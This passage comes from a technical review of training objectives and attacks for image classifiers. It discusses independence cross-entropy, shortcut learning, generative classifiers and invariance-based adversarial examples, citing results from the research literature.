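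Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38%. That figure compares iCE with the ResNet, although their errors in the table differ by 39.07 percentage points. The comparison also combines the effects of a new loss and a new architecture. On the same invertible network, iCE reduced the error by 22.4 points in the pixel test and 13.7 points in the texture test. Switching from the ResNet to the invertible network accounts for the other 16.7 and 14.1 points, so the architecture made slightly more difference than the loss in the texture test.

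It is unclear why the invertible network did better even with cross-entropy, but training settings may have contributed. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added class-revealing marks to MNIST and three other datasets, and found that a network's dependence on the marks correlated strongly with its learning rate. Networks trained with a small learning rate relied more on the actual content of the images, while long training reinforced dependence on the marks. A comparison between two architectures can therefore partly reflect differences in learning rate and training length.

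This objection applies less to the gain from iCE within one architecture. But in practice the loss includes both the nuisance classifier's penalty and the maximum-likelihood term, and either could have made the logits use the digit's shape. Separating their effects would require training a network with only one of them.

Even with iCE, the network misclassified more than a third of digits that people can read easily. The logits may still contain more information about the drawn digit than the softmax uses. One could test this by freezing the network, training a new readout of z_s on labelled digits without the pixel, and measuring its error.

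### Later uses of the same tests

In *Learning to Find Correlated Features by Maximizing Information Flow*, Shen, Li and Liu (2019) used the texture test to evaluate an objective that preserves information between the layers of an ordinary convolutional network. Their baseline network, trained without this objective, identified the digit correctly in about 12% of the test images, similar to the original ResNet, and predicted the digit associated with the texture in more than 95%.

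They report 54.54% accuracy on the digit for their own method and list 40.01% for iCE. The iCE figure is the original result (100% minus 59.99%) rather than a new training run. The comparison also depends on how they chose the final network. The 54.54% comes from the version that was most accurate on digits in validation images with shuffled textures, so they had already used the shift to choose it. When they chose the version that was most accurate on textures, its accuracy on the digit was 31.78%, lower than iCE's.

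Shen and colleagues also question what counts as a good score on this test. In training, the digit and the texture predict the label equally well, and nothing indicates which one the test will score. They therefore expect a network that learns both equally to get about 50% on the digit. The exact figure would be 55% if the network followed each cue half the time, because a random texture matches the digit in a tenth of the images. By this standard, the 40% for iCE is not far from the best a network could do without information about which cue is scored. A score close to 100% would require a preference for shapes over textures, which iCE does not provide.

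This argument is weaker for the pixel test. When the pixel is removed, only the digit identifies the class, so a network that had learned both cues could still answer correctly. The 34.73% error on this test is better evidence that the network trained with iCE did not make full use of the digit's shape.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, repeated the pixel test with a ResNet-20, though without iCE. The network again relied more on the pixel than on the digit, but less so when the digits varied less. In their main experiments, which used artificial shapes, colours and textures, networks relied more on features that covered more pixels and less on features that varied within a class. This helps explain the pixel result, because the pixel, though it covers the smallest possible area, looks the same in every image of its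 class, while handwriting varies. Wolff and Wolff cite an accuracy of 13% for the original pixel test, but an error of 73.80% corresponds to an accuracy of 26.2%.

The failure also occurs with photographs. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for all images of a class. They wanted to make the images useless to anyone who trained a network on them without permission. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified 15.56% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.01% after ordinary training. The accuracy of five other networks, including two small vision transformers, fell to between 11% and 22%.

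A network trained on unaltered images classified 99.52% of the altered training images correctly, so the objects in them were still recognizable. When Wu and colleagues transferred each pixel change to a randomly chosen training image, the network trained on the altered images gave the label associated with that change in 72.43% of cases. A network that had already learned CIFAR-10 also came to rely on the pixel after further training on the altered images.

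This would be a natural next test for iCE, because the photograph contains all the evidence the network needs and the shortcut is a single pixel. The training methods Wu and colleagues tried did not include iCE.

### When an invertible network cannot be inverted

The case for iCE depends on the network being unable to discard information. This holds in exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, 2020) showed that mathematically invertible networks can lose information in practice.

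A block that multiplies a number by 0.1 and then adds 0.123456789 can be undone by subtracting the constant and dividing by 0.1. After ten such blocks, the original number contributes only a ten-billionth of its value to the result. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding removes that contribution. Running the blocks backwards then multiplies the rounding error by ten billion. Behrmann and colleagues call this an exploding inverse.

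The type of block matters. An additive block, which replaces b with b + f(a), never shrinks b itself. An affine block also multiplies b by a factor that depends on a, and this factor can come arbitrarily close to zero. Behrmann and colleagues proved that for additive blocks there is a fixed limit on how much the inverse can magnify an error, while for affine blocks no limit holds for all inputs. They then trained classifiers of both types on CIFAR-10:

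| Blocks | Added penalty | Test accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | none | 89.73% | 0.043 |
| Additive | small likelihood term | 89.52% | 0.00099 |
| Affine | none | 89.07% | infinite |
| Affine | small likelihood term | 89.71% | 0.0013 |

The affine classifier without a penalty had normal accuracy, but running it backwards produced infinite values. It shrank small changes to the image in one direction by a factor of about 500 billion. Such a network effectively discards part of the image, as an ordinary network does.

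If this happened in a network trained with iCE, the class information could disappear from z_n without reaching the logits. The fully invertible RevNet is less exposed to this problem because its blocks are additive. The maximum-likelihood term in the iCE loss also helps, since its determinant penalises shrinking any direction towards zero. But the protection may be weaker than in the table, because Behrmann and colleagues' analysis assumes bell curves of a fixed width. iCE learns the widths, so a nuisance variable can shrink along with its bell curve without penalty.

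In a separate experiment with image generators, Behrmann and colleagues also found exploding inverses in additive networks trained only against an adversary. iCE also uses an adversary, but combines it with two other terms.

Metameric sampling also requires the inverse to be accurate on combinations of z_s and z_n that no training image produced, but the likelihood term stabilises the network only near the training data. Behrmann and colleagues tested Glow, an invertible image generator with affine blocks, after training it on CIFAR-10. It reconstructed CIFAR-10 images accurately, but the reconstruction error was infinite for 37.0% of texture photographs and for every image of random noise. A simple safeguard is to run each metamer forwards through the network and check that its logits match the intended ones.

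### Photographs and small perturbations

Jacobsen and colleagues showed the failure on ImageNet but tested iCE only on MNIST and its two variants. Reading notes on *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, on the researcher Amélie Royer's website, include the same criticism, as well as doubt about whether an analysis of fully invertible networks applies to the ordinary convolutional networks that most people use. The ResNet's errors on shiftMNIST show that ordinary networks have the problem too, but iCE in its original form requires an invertible network.

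The architecture can handle photographs, as its ImageNet results with cross-entropy show, so the nuisance classifier is a more likely obstacle. For an ImageNet photograph, it would have to detect information about 1,000 classes in almost 150,000 nuisance variables. A fully connected first layer with 1,000 units would need about 150 million weights, roughly six times as many as an entire ResNet-50. A smaller classifier could miss information that z_n still contains. Jeong and colleagues tested a related objective on photographs, but they used an ordinary encoder and a different penalty, so their results are not a test of iCE.

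Jacobsen and colleagues also did not measure how iCE affects a network's sensitivity to small perturbations. There is some reason to expect more sensitivity. As Wolff and Wolff recount, Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that image datasets contain many brittle patterns that predict the class but that people cannot perceive. iCE penalises any class information in z_n, so it pushes these patterns into the logits along with the object's visible shape. An attacker could then change the output by altering patterns that a network trained with cross-entropy might have ignored.

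## What other training objectives make a classifier use more of the class information?

Several objectives besides independence cross-entropy (iCE) train a classifier to use more of the evidence in an image, and most work with ordinary networks and photographs. Generative classifiers have the best recent results, but they were tested on naturally occurring images rather than on attacks that hold the classifier's output fixed.

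### Generative classifiers

A standard classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given each label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Since p(x) is the same for every class, the classifier picks the class with the largest p(x|y) p(y). Training lowers the average of −log p(x|y).

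Unlike cross-entropy, this loss stays high after the model has learned one feature that identifies the class. In the white-pixel dataset, a model that had learned only the position of each class's pixel would still predict the strokes of a "5" badly, so it would have to learn the strokes too to reduce the loss. If the pixel is missing from a test image, the image's probability falls by a similar amount under every class, so the predicted class depends on the strokes.

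Li and colleagues built generative classifiers for photographs from diffusion models. During training, they add random noise ε to an image and have the network predict that noise from the noisy image x_t and the label. The loss is the average of

‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To classify a new image, they add 100 different samples of noise, run the network on each of them with every possible label, and choose the label with the lowest average error. For text, they trained a language model that reads the label first and then predicts the words, and they chose the label that made the whole text most probable.

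They tested the method on five benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data:

- In Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land.
- In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.
- Camelyon17 contains tissue images, with test images from a hospital that supplied no training data.
- FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years.
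- CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic.

The "shifted" columns below give accuracy on images from the new hospital for Camelyon17 and on the worst-performing group for the other datasets, such as birds in front of the wrong background. "Best rival" is the highest figure among standard training and three methods that aim to reduce reliance on misleading cues.

| Benchmark | Standard, usual data | Generative, usual data | Standard, shifted | Best rival, shifted | Generative, shifted |
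|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest accuracy under distribution shift on all five datasets, but its lead over the best rival ranged from 0.5 points on CelebA to 46.5 on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, it lost more than ten points of accuracy on unshifted data.

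The diffusion models' lead on Waterbirds probably overstates their advantage. Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch, and the best rival on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice, reached only 32.9%. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) lists 62.5% for the same method when its settings are chosen by average accuracy. The diffusion models also worked on images compressed by an encoder that had already been trained on other data. With a simple compression fitted to each dataset instead, their accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 61.7%, while their accuracy on the new hospital in Camelyon17 rose to 93.8%. Both figures are still well above those of the rivals in the table.

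Model size probably doesn't explain the improvement. The diffusion model has 395 million weights and a ResNet-50 only 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and the generative text model was smaller than its standard counterpart. Another experiment, on CivilComments, compared three ways of training the same architecture. Predicting the label from the text gave 35.7% accuracy on the worst group. Adding the task of predicting the text without the label left this almost unchanged, at 35.4%, while predicting the text from the label raised it to 61.4%. The benefit therefore came from modelling each class separately, not just from learning more about the text.

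The main practical limit is the amount of computation needed to classify an image. With two classes and 100 noise samples, the network has to run 200 times, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 100,000 runs. For FMoW, Li and colleagues reduced the computation somewhat by using extra samples only for the five leading classes, but they still describe the amount required as impractically high.

### When the generative approach wins

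To find out when generative classifiers do better, Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell curve to each class and applies Bayes' rule. They used artificial data in which each example has a label y of −1 or 1. A "core" feature follows a bell curve centred on y with standard deviation σ = 0.15. A shortcut feature equals yB in 90% of examples and −yB in the rest, where B sets its size. About a thousand other features are noise.

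LDA's preference follows from its formula. If features are independent within each class, LDA weights each one by the difference between its two class averages, divided by its variance within a class. With unlimited data, the weights are

- core feature: 2 / 0.15² ≈ 89;
- shortcut: 1.6B / 0.36B² ≈ 4.4/B.

The shortcut has size B, so it changes the score by 4.4 in either direction, compared with about 89 for a typical core feature. Making the shortcut larger doesn't increase its influence, because its weight shrinks in proportion. Under cross-entropy, however, Puli and colleagues showed that a classifier is more likely to rely on a shortcut when it is larger. In the experiments, LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on it until there were thousands of examples.

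LDA's advantage disappears when the core feature is less consistent. With σ = 0.6, the core feature's typical contribution falls to 5.6, barely more than the shortcut's, and LDA did worse than logistic regression on both usual and shifted data. The results also depend on how noisy the extra features are. When they were very noisy, logistic regression used them to memorise the training examples, and LDA did better on both kinds of data. With little noise, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression did better on the usual data and LDA on the shifted data, as on CelebA and CivilComments.

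By the same formula, a shortcut that agreed with the label in 99.9% of examples would contribute about 500 to the score and outweigh the core feature. LDA exaggerates this effect by fitting a bell curve to a feature with only two values, but any generative classifier will give a feature more weight as exceptions become rarer. A white pixel that never moves within a class is more consistent than any handwritten stroke. A generative classifier should therefore work well when the pixel is missing, but it might still misclassify a "5" that has the pixel of a "3".

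### The label is a small part of the likelihood

Early attempts at generative classification with invertible networks had a more basic problem. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, split the loss for an image and its label into two parts:

−log p(x,y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x).

On CIFAR-10, their model needed about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 pixel values, so the first part of the loss came to more than 10,000 bits. For a model that ignores the label, the second part adds only 3.3 bits, or 0.03% of the total, so learning to predict fur and grass slightly better can lower the loss more than learning to tell cats from dogs.

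Their basic model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Giving the label term more weight raised this to 83.2%. A version that kept the class in a separate group of variables, like the semantic variables in the fully invertible RevNet, reached 84.0%. Li and colleagues' diffusion models needed neither change, but four of their five benchmarks have only two classes.

Fetaya and colleagues also tested a safeguard that generative classifiers seem to offer, which is to reject any image that is improbable under every class. They blended pairs of images from different classes and checked whether the model rejected at least one blend from each pair. On MNIST, it did for 99.5% of the pairs. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every blend, even though the same threshold rejected about a fifth of real test images.

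An attack that searched along such paths evaded both the classifier and the detector for every CIFAR-10 image, with changes of at most 33/255 in the ℓ₂ norm. On MNIST it never succeeded, even with a limit of 1.5. To find out why, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 pictures. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it now accepted blends, as the CIFAR-10 model had. They conclude that variation unrelated to the class causes this vulnerability.

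They also proved that a nearly perfect fit to the data doesn't guarantee that a model can detect attacks. In their example, one class lies mostly in a thin shell around a ball, with a small share inside the ball. The model spreads that class's probability evenly over both. In high dimensions, almost all the volume is in the shell, so the overall fit remains excellent, but the model gives the class far too little probability inside the ball and assigns that region to another class. An attacker can then move a point a short distance from the shell into the ball, which makes the output wrong and raises the likelihood.

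These attacks exploit sensitivity, since the true class stays the same. The blending result also matters for excessive invariance, because a detector that accepts every image in a blend from a dog to a truck cannot flag the change.

### An adjustable balance between image and label

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, made the weight of the label an explicit setting. Their model, the IB-INN, is an invertible network that maps each image to a point z, with a round cluster of points for each class. Its loss is

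L = L_X − β L_Y,

where L_X is the average of −log p(x) and L_Y is the average of log p(y|x). With β = 1, this is the plain generative loss apart from a constant. A larger β gives more weight to the label. Ardizzone and colleagues derived the loss from the information bottleneck, and had to add a little noise to each image, because the information that an invertible network keeps about a noiseless image is infinite.

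The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The "balanced" setting is β = 3,072, the number of pixel values in an image. Fewer bits per pixel value mean a better model of the images.

| Training | Classification error | Bits per pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generative loss | 61.75% | 4.81 |
| IB-INN, balanced | 10.27% | 5.25 |
| Label term only | 8.72% | 17.27 |
| Ordinary ResNet | 6.51% | – |

The balanced network lost little in either respect, and its confidence matched its accuracy better than the ResNet's did. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) used the same loss, also because models trained on likelihood alone classify poorly even on mildly difficult tasks.

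Metameric sampling is possible in the IB-INN even though it has no separate nuisance variables. All the clusters are round and equally wide, so the log-odds between classes a and b depend on z only through z·(μ_a − μ_b), where μ_a and μ_b are the cluster centres. With ten classes, these differences span at most nine directions out of 3,072. An attacker could keep the coordinates along those nine directions and copy the other 3,063 from another image without changing any class probability.

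Whether the picture shows another class after the attack depends on how well the clusters fit. If they fit perfectly, the other coordinates are independent of the class, and the attack can change only things like pose and background. Raising β improves accuracy but worsens the fit, so the setting that classifies best may also be the most vulnerable to the attack. Running metameric sampling at several values of β would test this.

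There is some evidence that the IB-INN used only part of what identifies an object. Ardizzone and colleagues generated images of frogs from the network and got only frog-like textures, from which they infer that the classifier recognised frogs by texture alone. However, Li and colleagues caution that a generative classifier can use a feature that its samples don't show. Mixing the model's probabilities for every class with those of the same unrelated model changes the samples but not the ranking of the classes. The frog samples are therefore a reason to test whether changing the shape changes the output, but they don't prove that it wouldn't.

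### Penalties for recognising destroyed images

Another approach is to show the network images that have lost their content and penalise it for still predicting the original class. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cut ImageNet photographs into square patches, then shuffled the patches, rotated each one separately, or covered the centre with patches from the edge. People could no longer recognise most of the resulting images. A vision transformer still classified 57.8% of the photographs correctly after patches 32 pixels wide were shuffled, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

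Part of this comes from how these networks divide an image. With patches 24 pixels wide, which cut across the network's own 16-pixel grid, accuracy fell to 32.9%. A comparable convolutional network's accuracy was 9.2%.

Qin and colleagues then added a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_CE + λ L_neg,

where L_CE is the cross-entropy on normal images and L_neg depends on the destroyed ones. In one version, L_neg is the cross-entropy between the network's output and a uniform distribution, so the best answer to a destroyed image is equal probability for every class. Another version rewards a large ℓ₂ distance between the probabilities for the original and those for the destroyed image.

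Oddly, the loss in the distance version is lowest when the network confidently assigns the destroyed image to a wrong class, rather than when it gives every class equal probability. If the network gives the original a probability of 1 for magpie, equal probabilities for the destroyed image produce a distance of about 1, while a probability of 1 for a wrong class produces √2, or about 1.41. Qin and colleagues report that accuracy on destroyed images fell close to chance with all their penalties, but a confidently wrong network would also produce that result.

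The gains on recognisable images were small but fairly consistent. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, the uniform penalty with rotated patches raised accuracy from 77.6% to 78.2% on normal photographs, from 50.8% to 52.4% on corrupted ones, and from 20.3% to 21.4% on drawings and other artistic versions. The penalties also helped a network that was first trained on a dataset ten times as large. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the share of answers that matched the texture fell from 71.7% to 66.5%.

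The destroyed images belong in the garbage class, so they would not count as invariance-based adversarial examples under the bounded definition of 2020. The penalty trains the network not to treat certain cues as enough by themselves, but the training images don't include any that were changed from one class to another, such as a goose turned into a terrier. The penalty also covers only the kinds of damage its designers thought of.

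### Lower bounds on sensitivity

Instead of choosing particular changes, one can require a network to respond to every change. Research on uncertainty took up this idea to prevent "feature collapse", in which a network gives an unfamiliar image the same internal features as a familiar one. The usual requirement, as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) presents it, is a bi-Lipschitz constraint:

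K_L · d(x₁,x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁,x₂),

where f gives the features and d is a distance. The upper bound limits oversensitivity. A constant function satisfies it perfectly, so only the lower bound keeps different images apart.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, approximated the constraint with a penalty on gradients. Their network, called DUQ, gives each class a score between 0 and 1 that rises as the image's features approach the class's centre. They added

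λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

to the loss, where K_c is the score for class c. The penalty is two-sided, because it grows when the gradient is too small as well as when it is too large.

They trained the network on CIFAR-10 and measured the probability that it was more certain about a random CIFAR-10 image than about a random photograph of a house number. The penalty raised this probability from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. When they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on digits, the best setting raised the probability only from 0.948 to 0.955, and a strong penalty lowered it.

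Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation for this speculative, since a gradient covers only one direction at each point and the penalty does not constrain the function in directions at right angles to it. For example, a function that returns the brightness of one pixel has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it satisfies the penalty exactly even though it does not depend on any other pixel.

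A true lower bound is harder to evade. One way to get one is to build the network from blocks that output x + g(x), where g stretches any difference by at most a factor c below 1. Two images then stay at least (1 − c) times as far apart after each block as before it. But this guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.9, ten blocks guarantee only a ten-billionth of the original distance. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a network whose overall upper and lower bounds the designer can set directly, and uses it in place of DUQ's penalty.

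Even an exact bound on the features does not prevent excessive invariance in the decision. A fully invertible RevNet gives every image a different complete output, but metameric sampling can still find different images with the same logits. The bound cannot apply to the logits because no continuous function can map 784 pixel values to ten numbers and give every image a different result.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that the constraint depends on a fixed distance, which is hard to choose for complex data. In pixel distance, shifting a "3" sideways can be a larger change than turning it into a "5", so the bound would require a stronger response to the shift, even though it leaves the class unchanged. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) instead states the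 requirement in terms of semantic distance, which is closer to what a classifier needs, but measuring that distance would require the oracle.

Sensitivity to everything can also make classification harder. Van Amersfoort and colleagues imagine a task where the label depends on one variable and a second is irrelevant. If the second suddenly takes an extreme value, a medical system should probably raise an alarm when that variable is a blood test but not when it is the temperature on a distant planet, even though the training labels are the same in both cases.

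### Training predictors to disagree

When two cues fit the training labels equally well, a network can learn a separate predictor for each and leave the choice until later. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, gives one network several output layers, or "heads". All of them learn to predict the training labels, but on a second set of images without labels, the method makes their predictions as independent as possible. The loss is

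Σᵢ L_CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the prediction of head i on an unlabelled image. The last term keeps a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label. A person then labels a few images on which the heads disagree most, 16 in most experiments, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

This can work, for example, on Shah and colleagues' joined pictures, where a "0" always appears with a car and a "1" with a truck during training. Suppose the unlabelled set contains all four combinations equally often. If both heads use the digit, their predictions have 1 bit of mutual information, but if one uses the digit and the other uses the vehicle, the mutual information is zero and the loss is lower. On this task, DivDis recognised the vehicle with more than 75% accuracy, while standard training did no better than guessing.

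Lee and colleagues also made a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird has the matching background. DivDis got 82.4% of the worst group right, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. On Camelyon17 it reached 90.4% at the new hospital, almost the same as Li and colleagues' generative classifier, which used no unlabelled images from outside the training hospitals. DivDis did worse on CelebA, where it got 55.0% of the worst group right. Just Train Twice got 81.1% when the researchers used group labels to choose its settings and 40.6% when they did not.

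DivDis depends heavily on the unlabelled images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) varied how often the shortcut gives the right answer in that set. It tested both DivDis and D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains a second model to fit the training labels while contradicting the first model on other data. DivDis did best when the shortcut was right 50% of the time, and D-BAT did best when it was always wrong. Each method lost up to 30 points of accuracy in other settings.

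If every "0" in the unlabelled joined pictures is paired with a truck, a head that uses the digit and a head that uses the vehicle always give opposite answers. Each prediction then determines the other, so the two share 1 bit of information. DivDis therefore penalises this correct division, whereas D-BAT rewards it. If the unlabelled images have the same pairings as the training images, neither method can separate the two cues.

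Benoit and colleagues also found that using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best could lower performance by up to 20 points. Training more than two predictors did not meaningfully improve results, which is a problem for images with many possible shortcuts.

### Prior knowledge and changes of class

These objectives differ in what the designer has to supply besides labelled training images, and in which errors they discourage.

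| Objective | What the designer supplies | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Generative classifier | a model of the images in each class | ignoring features that vary consistently with the class |
| IB-INN | an invertible network and a value for β | the same, to a degree that depends on β |
| Negative augmentation | transformations that destroy the content | relying on cues that survive the damage |
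| Lower bound on sensitivity | a distance between images | giving different images the same features |
| DivDis | unlabelled images that break the shortcut, plus a few labels | using only one of several sufficient cues |

iCE requires less outside knowledge than DivDis or negative augmentation, since the nuisance classifier learns what to remove from the labelled images alone. Generative classifiers have the same advantage, and they also have results on photographs.

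None of the five objectives trains on images whose class has changed, but the benchmarks test for some changes of this kind. For example, a classifier that labels a land bird in front of water as a water bird gives the same output as it would for a water bird in front of the same water. Improving performance on the worst Waterbirds group therefore reduces one form of excessive invariance, in which the object changes but a familiar cue stays.

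An attacker can search for anything the trained network ignores, not just familiar cues. Training on invariance-based adversarial examples with their new labels would address this directly, but someone has to decide what each altered image now shows.

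## Does training against small perturbations make a classifier too invariant?

Adversarial training gives every image in the epsilon-ball the original image's label. This avoids having to label the altered images, but it trains the classifier to ignore any change of class within the ball. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* argues that pixel norms make this problem unavoidable. It also reports that, on digits whose class had changed, several networks built to resist small perturbations agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

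### Why no single epsilon works

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every image x, all images of the same class are closer to x than any image of another class:

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x).

A distance that breaks this rule is misaligned, and pixel norms often break it. Suppose changing 20 pixels turns a "3" into a "5", while moving the same "3" slightly to the right changes 100 pixels. By the ℓ₀ count, the "5" is closer to the original than the shifted "3" is.

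If epsilon is below 20, the ball around the original contains neither the "5" nor the shifted "3", so a classifier can be constant throughout the ball and still misclassify the shifted digit. If epsilon is 20 or more, the ball contains the "5", and a classifier that is constant throughout the ball must misclassify it as a "3". The threshold between these cases is ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives x another class.

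The argument is stronger for a large epsilon than for a small one. Training with a small epsilon allows the classifier to misread the shifted "3", but the classifier may have learned to recognise it in some other way, such as from shifted training images. With a large epsilon, the classifier must misread the "5" to satisfy the training objective perfectly.

The epsilon at which training starts to make a classifier too invariant also differs between images. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so an epsilon that suits one digit can be too large for another.

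A better distance would remove the conflict, but Lemma 4 in Tramèr and colleagues' paper shows that a perfectly aligned distance is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, one could store a single example of each digit and give any new image the label of the nearest one. Alignment guarantees that the nearest example has the right class, so this classifier would never make a mistake. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, one could construct an aligned distance by setting the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier assigns them the same class and to 1 otherwise.

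The lemma's standard for an aligned distance is very demanding, because every "3", in any handwriting, must be closer to x than any "5". The lemma does not rule out a distance whose balls cover many nuisance changes and few semantic ones, which could be enough for a defender.

### A classifier that rounds its input

The conflict is easiest to see in a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before a neural network processes the image. Jacobsen and colleagues use this example because most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1. Rounding therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, and it undoes most changes smaller than 0.5 per pixel, which makes the classifier very robust in the ℓ∞ norm.

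Rounding each pixel to black or white also makes the classifier easy to deceive. Starting from a white "1" on black, an attacker can draw the missing strokes of a "4" with a brightness of 0.49 and dim the strokes of the "1" to 0.51. A person sees a "4" whose strokes all look equally bright. The classifier rounds the new strokes to black and the old ones to white, so the network receives the same "1" as before. Training the network better would not help, because the rounding removes the difference before the image reaches it.

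### Turning one digit into another

To test networks that researchers had actually proposed as defences, Tramèr and colleagues needed digits whose class had changed within a small ball. Their automated ℓ₀ attack works as follows for an "8":

1. Collect the training digits of all other classes, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Rotate these digits by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Keep the result that differs from the "8" in the fewest pixels, which might be a "3".
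3. Mark the pixels where the "8" and the aligned "3" differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every possible subset of the clusters to the "8". Three clusters give eight candidates.
5. Use an image generator to estimate how probable each candidate is as a picture of its new class, and choose among the candidates on that basis.

In the paper's illustrated example, only one of three clusters is needed to turn the "8" into a "3". The other two would adjust details of the handwriting. On average, selecting clusters this way halved the number of changed pixels, and the successful images differed from the originals in 25.9 pixels.

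The simpler ℓ∞ attack starts from a promising target class, such as "7" or "4" for a "1". It aligns a training digit of that class with the original image, then moves each pixel of the original towards that digit by at most epsilon. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the same limit.

The attacks do not use a classifier. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers wanted one set of images to test on every network. "Success" therefore means only that people gave the altered image a new label. Whether the image is an invariance-based adversarial example depends on how a given network classifies it.

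Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. They all gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so carelessness does not explain their disagreements about the altered ones. The table shows how often the label changed.

| Limit on the change | Automated attack | Handmade images |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀, about 25 pixels | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

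The large gap at 0.4 suggests that the automated attack misses most of the class changes that are possible within that ball.

The 55% figure needs a correction or at least an explanation, because the paper's counts for the 100 images add up to 107. It reports that at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new digit for 55 images and on the original digit for 34, with no consensus on 18. The 2019 version gives 48, 34 and 18, which add up to 100, although its table also lists 55%. The higher figure probably counts every image for which the most common answer was a new digit, even if fewer than 70% of the judges chose it. Similarly, the 2019 text reports 14 changed labels for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, while the table lists 21%. Under the 70% threshold, the success rates of both attacks were therefore somewhat lower than the headline 55% and 21%.

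### How often networks agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six networks on the automated images that people had given a new label. Two of the networks had undergone adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient and returns to the ball whenever it leaves it. ABS is a generative classifier, Binary-ABS is a version that also rounds its input, and ℓ₀ Sparse filters the image with a sparse Fourier transform. All six agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. On the altered ones, they agreed with the new human label in the following share of cases:

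| Network | ℓ₀ | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ up to 0.3 | 56%† | 0% | 16%† |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ℓ₀ Sparse | 38% | 19%† | 27%† |
| Adversarial training, ℓ₂ up to 2 | 27%† | 5%† | 19%† |

A dagger marks a change whose kind or size falls outside the defence's claimed robustness. The network still misclassifies these images, but the errors don't contradict that claim.

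The samples are small, with about 55 images in the first column of results, 21 in the next and 37 in the last, judging by the success rates. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the undefended network classified seven images correctly and ABS three, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in the ℓ₀ column is more convincing, since the undefended network classified 44 images correctly and no other model more than 32.

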